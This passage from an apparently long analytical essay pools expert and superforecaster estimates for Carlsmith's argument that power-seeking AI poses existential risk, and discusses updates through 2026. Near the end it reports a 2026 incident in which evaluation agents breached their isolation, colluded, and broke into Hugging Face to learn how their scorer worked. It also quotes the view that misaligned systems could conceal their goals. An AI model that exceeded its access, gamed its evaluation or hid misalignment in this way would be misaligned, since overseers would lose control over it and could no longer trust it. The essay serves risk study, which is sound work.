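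The pools below are calculated from the spreadsheet. Expert 2's 0.0% could be a true zero or a rounded figure, and three other people gave inexact answers. The high readings use 0.05% for Expert 2 and 1%, 0.5% and 20% for the other three. The low readings use the probabilities implied by these four people's answers to the premises, with upper limits where they gave no exact number.

| Answers pooled | Arithmetic pool | Median pool | Geometric-odds pool |
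|---|---|---|---|
| 18 numerical answers, with 0.0% as exactly zero | 2.6% | 0.25% | 0% |
| 17 numerical answers above zero | 2.8% | 0.3% | 0.17% |
| All 21, high readings | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.23% |
| All 21, low readings | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

The arithmetic pool is again many times the geometric-odds pool, which a single zero again reduces to zero. Unlike the twelve reviewers' pools, the superforecasters' pools are below Carlsmith's 5% under every rule and reading. Of the 18 people who gave a number, 13 gave less than 5%, two gave exactly 5% and three gave more.

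The arithmetic pool of the first answers is about ten times their median. If the final answers were anywhere near as spread out, their arithmetic pool could have been close to Carlsmith's figure, even though their median was 1%. Someone who thinks each panel member is equally likely to be right should use a number higher than 1%.

### The question about multiplying

The superforecasters' form had one question that the earlier reviewers' form lacked. It described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether multiplying gave a significantly different answer from a direct estimate and, if so, in which direction. The spreadsheet has no column for the replies, but the probabilities are some evidence of what they were. Of the 18 people who gave a numerical final probability, 13 gave one roughly equal to their chain product. Three of the other five differences probably have other explanations. In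 the remaining two, Non-expert 1 went up from 2.8% to 5% and Non-expert 6 went down from 16% to 12%.

Few of the panel visibly corrected their answers after reading a warning that the chain might bias them downward. They may have considered the warning and found no gap, or they may have simply multiplied their probabilities, as some of the twelve reviewers did. The gap between 0.2% and 1% in May 2023 is also poor evidence of the fallacy, because it compares medians that may belong to different people.

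### Catastrophe by 2200

Good Judgment also asked about AGI. The final medians were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, the panel gave a 6% chance that loss of control of AGI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200. The Future Fund's own estimate for nearly the same question was 15%, and it had offered prizes for arguments that would move that estimate below 7%.

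Multiplying 40% by 6% gives a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and humanity then loses control disastrously by 2200. That is more than twice the panel's 1% for catastrophe by 2070. The figures are compatible because the later deadline allows another 130 years and the AGI question doesn't require all six premises. Even if the whole 1% falls in worlds with AGI by 2070, it accounts for 1 of the 2.4 percentage points, leaving 1.4 for later disasters or other routes. The 0.2% from multiplying the premises' probabilities is harder to reconcile with the 2.4%, because later disasters and other routes would have to account for more than nine-tenths of the risk.

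The 80% for APS systems by 2070 is also surprisingly far from the 40% for AGI. Carlsmith accepted that both could be right, since the bar for APS systems is lower, but questioned whether the definitions justify so large a gap. Superforecasters in another project, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, gave very different answers. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance but "advanced AI" by 2060 a 50% chance. Small changes in what counts as AGI evidently change these forecasts a great deal, so the 40% should not be read as a settled superforecaster view.

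### How far Carlsmith moved

Carlsmith said the results had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view but hadn't changed it much. He was mostly unpersuaded by the written arguments. He was also unsure how much to defer to bare numbers on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did. He was especially reluctant to defer on Catastrophe, which he regarded as largely a question of ethics. But that premise explains only a small part of the disagreement, since the panel's medians still multiply to just 0.5% when his 95% replaces its 40%.

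The more someone expected the result, the less it should change their mind. Suppose someone starts at 10% and would move to 15% if the superforecasters turned out to be at least as worried. If they gave that a 50% chance, then to be consistent they must drop to 5% on learning that the superforecasters are less worried. If they had already given the less worried result an 80% chance, they need only drop to 8.75%, because 20% × 15% + 80% × 8.75% = 10%. Carlsmith hadn't written down a forecast beforehand, but thought he would have expected lower numbers.

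Carlsmith was mostly unpersuaded by the superforecasters' written arguments, but this is a weaker reason to discount their numbers, because they earned their reputation by forecasting accurately rather than by writing persuasive essays. He suspected that much of the dispute is about how heavily to weigh considerations that everyone already knows, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage there. If so, their numbers could deserve weight even if their reviews contained nothing new. David Mathers, commenting on Carlsmith's post, added that the panel was a mostly outside check on a belief that large effective altruist organisations were using to decide how to allocate their money.

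The argument against deferring to the superforecasters is that their track record is narrow. Doing well on questions that resolve within a year shows skill at judging how often things change in a year. The news also gives most people a workable understanding of geopolitics, which they lacked for AI in 2022. In one early result from the tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4 seems to have cost about $60 million by early 2023. This is limited evidence, because it is only one question and forecasts of slow progress tend to be proved wrong sooner than forecasts of fast progress. But it is a reason not to assume that an advantage in geopolitics carries over to AI.

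More discussion may not close the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the tournament brought superforecasters and specialists together and offered prizes for accuracy, in the hope that their views would converge. On most risks they didn't. A participant told Carlsmith that their group had hardly argued at all, so the result may be weak evidence about what serious argument can do. The Forecasting Research Institute later designed a project around the disagreement about AI and brought together 22 people from both sides. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

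A reader could reasonably give the Good Judgment panel considerable weight on how societies handle damage and recover from it, since that is closer to what its members have forecast before. Using the panel's 5% for Disempowerment with Carlsmith's other five figures would lower his total substantially, to 0.6%. Accepting the panel's total would also require trusting its judgement about systems that nobody had yet built.

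### Whom the panels stand for

We can't generalise from either panel as pollsters do from a sample, because we don't know enough about how their members were chosen. Carlsmith gave no selection rule for the twelve reviewers. The superforecasters qualified through their accuracy on unrelated questions, which is a clearer standard and has nothing to do with their opinions on AI. But the public material doesn't explain how Good Judgment chose these 21 from its pool or what made ten of them AI experts. The experts' totals differ little from the non-experts'. The median is 0.15% for the experts and 0.35% for the non-experts who gave a number, and the averages are 2.9% and 2.3%.

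Even a random sample of superforecasters would not represent good forecasters in general. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, put misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25% in the same month that Good Judgment collected its first answers. Samotsvety's question had a later deadline and didn't require the six premises, but those differences would have to have a large effect to explain the gap between 25% and the superforecasters' median of 0.3%.

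Merging the panels would make the problem worse. Pooling the twelve reviewers with the 18 superforecasters who gave numbers produces an arithmetic pool of 8.3% and a median of 0.5%. Giving each panel half the weight raises the arithmetic pool to 9.7%, a difference that comes entirely from how many people each organisation happened to recruit. The effect is larger in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, where the arithmetic average of the two camps' figures is 10% if the camps count equally and 5% if the sceptics count three times as much.

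## Reading the pools in 2026

The newest of the twelve reviews appeared in July 2023, and the other eleven were public before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, people have learned a great deal about how fast AI systems can improve, but much less about whether those systems would take power from humans. The reviewers' Timelines figures are therefore the most out of date. They also ranged from Wallace's 10% to Anonymous 2's apparent 99% or more.

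### How close current systems are to the APS bar

Current systems satisfy the planning part of Carlsmith's three-part definition most clearly. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he counts systems even if they plan only when given a task, and he doesn't require long-term goals or the ability to modify themselves. A program that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify, because it isn't choosing its actions to achieve anything. In 2021 he left open whether a text generator like GPT-3 did any planning internally. Today's agents write code, run it, look at the results and try something else, sometimes for hours, which is much closer to what he described.

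METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

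These results are impressive, but they don't establish what Carlsmith calls advanced capability. Completing half of a set of long tasks is a lower standard than beating the best humans and automating the work more or less fully. As of February 2026, AI systems beat the best humans only at a narrow range of tasks, such as chess, Go and weather forecasting, according to *the simple case for ai catastrophe in four steps* (2026). More capable models have come out since. But even Kokotajlo, who expects very fast progress, was still forecasting in 2026 when AI companies could do without human software engineers, so he evidently didn't think they already could.

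Strategic awareness is harder to test. Current chatbots can explain what would happen if they had more computing power, but Carlsmith also requires a system to use that knowledge in its own plans. Nobody measures situational awareness (a system's understanding of its own circumstances) well, but Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives one observer's impression that it is improving about as fast as the time horizons METR measures.

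Readers can disagree about whether some systems already qualify under Carlsmith's wording, because he asks for superiority on "some set" of powerful tasks. A reader who thinks hacking alone is enough will judge current systems closer to the threshold than one who also expects scientific research and political strategy. Carlsmith's own preferred threshold, which he mentions in a note, is stricter. It requires machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, which no current system can do.

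According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. This is evidence that the world hasn't reached the situation the fifth premise describes. It is weaker evidence about the first premise and doesn't settle it, because some systems above Carlsmith's bar would not be very threatening.

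The premise also leaves another 44 years, since it only requires APS systems to become feasible by 2070. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that a probability below 10% seemed to him "weirdly confident". Wallace's 10% is exactly at that limit and looks very hard to defend now. Garfinkel's 30% and Aschenbrenner's 25% look too low as well, though a long stall in progress could still make them look sensible.

Some forecasters who expect AI to advance quickly still allow for such a stall. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that artificial superintelligence would arrive after 2195, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2165. Superintelligence requires much more capability than an APS system, so they should give a lower probability to having no APS systems by 2070 than to having no superintelligence by then. Still, about 90% for Timelines seems more reasonable than certainty.

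### Granting the first premise

The reviewers' chain products show what their other answers imply if the first premise is true. Dividing a chain product by the Timelines figure removes that premise:

P(catastrophe | APS systems feasible by 2070) = chain product / Timelines

This section uses chain products because the reviewers' final probabilities don't all come from multiplying the premises. All the results below are calculated from the public spreadsheet. Anonymous 2 has no chain product, so the stated limit of 0.001% is used instead. Wallace's figure again covers only five premises.

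| Reviewer | Timelines | Chain product | With Timelines granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 0.001% (stated limit) | 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Wallace | 10% | 1.7% | 17.1% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Nanda | 65% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 11.4% | 15.2% |
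| Lifland | 65% | 30.0% | 46.2% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 43.5% | 56.6% |
| Soares | 85% | 76.7% | 90.3% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% |

The next table pools the twelve reviewers, without Carlsmith. Its last row also grants the second premise, Incentives.

| Premises granted | Arithmetic pool | Median pool | Geometric-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Timelines | 21.0% | 10.1% | 2.5% |
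| Timelines and Incentives | 24.5% | 14.7% | 4.1% |

Granting Timelines multiplies the median by 3.5, the geometric-odds pool by 2.1 and the arithmetic pool by 1.4. The median moves most because Wallace's answer goes from fifth lowest to ninth lowest, which changes the middle two answers from Anonymous 1's and Tarsney's to Tarsney's and Nanda's. Those two are far apart, at 6.4% and 13.8%, and the median falls midway between them. If Wallace's answer had stayed at 1.7% while everyone else's rose, the median would have been only 4.5%.

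The arithmetic pool moves least because the people who contribute most to it already expected APS systems by 2070. Soares's answer rises by a factor of only 1.18 and Kokotajlo's by 1.3. In the geometric-odds pool, Wallace's tenfold rise in probability increases the pooled odds by only 23%, since he is one of twelve. Thorstad and Anonymous 2 keep that pool low, and granting Timelines hardly changes either one's answer. If Anonymous 2 meant 0.99% rather than 99%, granting Timelines would raise that reviewer's limit to 0.1% and the geometric-odds pool to 3.7%.

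A reader who gives Timelines a 90% probability instead of treating it as certain can multiply each reviewer's last figure by 0.9 before pooling. The three pools are then 18.9%, 9.1% and 2.1%.

There is also a reasonable case for granting the Incentives premise. In 2021, Carlsmith noted that AI systems mostly lacked planning or strategic awareness, and thought this might be a clue to what would be economically important later. AI companies now sell agents, and *the simple case for ai catastrophe in four steps* points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI have all named human-level or superhuman AI as their goal and spent billions of dollars on it. Thorstad's 20% for this premise, and the 50% that Nanda and both anonymous reviewers gave, now look low. Granting both premises brings Carlsmith's total to 9.9%. Soares's figure doesn't change, because his answer on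 Alignment difficulty did not assume the incentives.

### Why the division is only a rough update

The reviewers estimated the later premises assuming only that APS systems would become feasible at some time before 2070. If the systems arrived in 2030, there would be much less time to prepare. When Carlsmith explained his 40% for Alignment difficulty, he mentioned that 50 years is a long time to make progress. Aschenbrenner was more optimistic about the later premises partly because he expected a delay, so dividing by his 25% removes the delay but keeps optimism that partly depended on it.

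Early arrival also leaves more time for things to go wrong before the 2070 deadline. If APS systems became feasible in 2065, a catastrophe would count only if people lost control of them within five years. Carlsmith wrote that his numbers would be higher for later dates, and higher still if he assumed that sufficiently advanced systems existed. But the first systems to pass the APS threshold may be weak, and their arrival would be little evidence of how people would cope with stronger ones.

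Anyone who is surprised about one premise may also change their mind about others. Wallace, for example, tied building APS systems to understanding their motivations. If developers build such a system without that understanding, the reasoning behind his 10% was wrong, and his 30% for Alignment difficulty probably needs to rise too. If they do understand it well, he was right about the connection and wrong only about the date.

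These revisions can lower the risk as well as raise it. Between the superforecasters' two rounds, their median for Timelines rose, but the one for Disempowerment fell by more than half. Multiplying their medians for the last five premises gives 1.3% in the first round and 0.3% in the second. New people joining could explain some of that change, but it is still a reason not to update one figure and assume that the others would have stayed the same.

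The division also leaves everyone's weight unchanged, although the arrival of APS systems would be a reason to trust Wallace less and Soares more. Weighting each person by their Timelines figure raises the arithmetic pool only slightly, from 21.0% with equal weights to 23.8%.

### Agents acting without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

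To help with their task, the agents gained access that nobody had given them. This is a small example of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, and it makes near-zero answers on Alignment difficulty, such as Thorstad's 0.1%, harder to defend. It is also some evidence of strategic awareness, since their plans took account of how people were testing them. But getting information about a scorer is much more limited than seeking power over people, and a system might do the first without being disposed to do the second.

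The incident is much weaker evidence for the fourth premise, High-impact failures. The premise concerns deployed systems, but these agents were in an evaluation, and the damage was far below the trillion dollars the premise requires. The premise counts damage from all such failures together, so a thousand incidents costing a billion dollars each would be enough, but one break-in doesn't indicate how likely that is.

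Carlsmith expected incidents like the Hugging Face attack whether or not the fourth premise was true. He thought the premise would hold only if people responded inadequately to the smaller failures that came first. Serious failures might lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. But he thought automated AI development might move too fast for people to learn from each failure, or developers who used safer methods might be at a disadvantage. How companies and governments respond to the attack will probably be better evidence about the premise than the attack itself.

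Luisa Rodriguez raised a similar point with Kokotajlo in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), asking why OpenAI couldn't learn from the attack and keep fixing problems as they appeared. He answered that some failures may stay hidden until it is too late, because a capable system that knows it is misaligned could conceal this until it no longer needs to. If he is right, neither a run of visible incidents nor a quiet year is a good measure of the danger, because the visible failures come from systems that didn't hide them successfully.

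### What Carlsmith and the reviewers have said since

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no deadline and no figures for the six premises, and his estimate wasn't limited to scenarios in which all six hold. His May 2022 estimate was already above 10%, so the new statement doesn't show whether his estimate has risen.

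He did say he had become more pessimistic after spending much of a year working out the most promising plan he could for aligning superintelligence. The plan relies either on luck, meaning that alignment doesn't require major scientific advances in a hurry, or on AI systems making those advances. In the second case, people would depend on systems that they barely understand, and that might be working against them, while under intense commercial and political pressure. This worry bears most directly on Alignment difficulty, but he hasn't published a new figure for it.

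Kokotajlo's views seem to have changed less. The public spreadsheet lists his median date for the first premise as 2030. In July 2026 he told Rodriguez that his median for fully automating AI research and development, a different milestone, was the end of 2028. He also said that under current conditions AI systems were more likely than not to turn on humans. That is consistent with his earlier 65% but is a different claim, since the systems could turn on people and fail.

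Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have also proposed Plan A, a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. They put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it did happen, he said, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. This figure depends on a policy that none of Carlsmith's reviewers assumed, so it can't replace Kokotajlo's old answer in the pools.

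His dates have moved in both directions within a few months. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported in January that he was pushing his timeline back. By the next quarterly update from the AI Futures Project, his median for an "automated coder" had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The group defines an automated coder as AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. It attributed the change partly to a new version of METR's time-horizon test and results for recently tested models. Because these forecasts depend so heavily on one series of measurements, they will probably keep moving.

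Lifland doesn't seem to have updated his 30%. Aschenbrenner, Nanda, Soares, Thorstad and Garfinkel don't appear to have published new probabilities for Carlsmith's question in 2025 or 2026 either, so nobody can repeat the original pools with current answers.

Recent estimates from other well-known people can't replace the reviewers' numbers, because these people weren't all answering the same question. Axios lists 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who added that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess". Some may have meant extinction and others any catastrophic outcome, over different periods and from different causes. The twelve reviewers' numbers are older, but they at least concern the same six premises and the same deadline.
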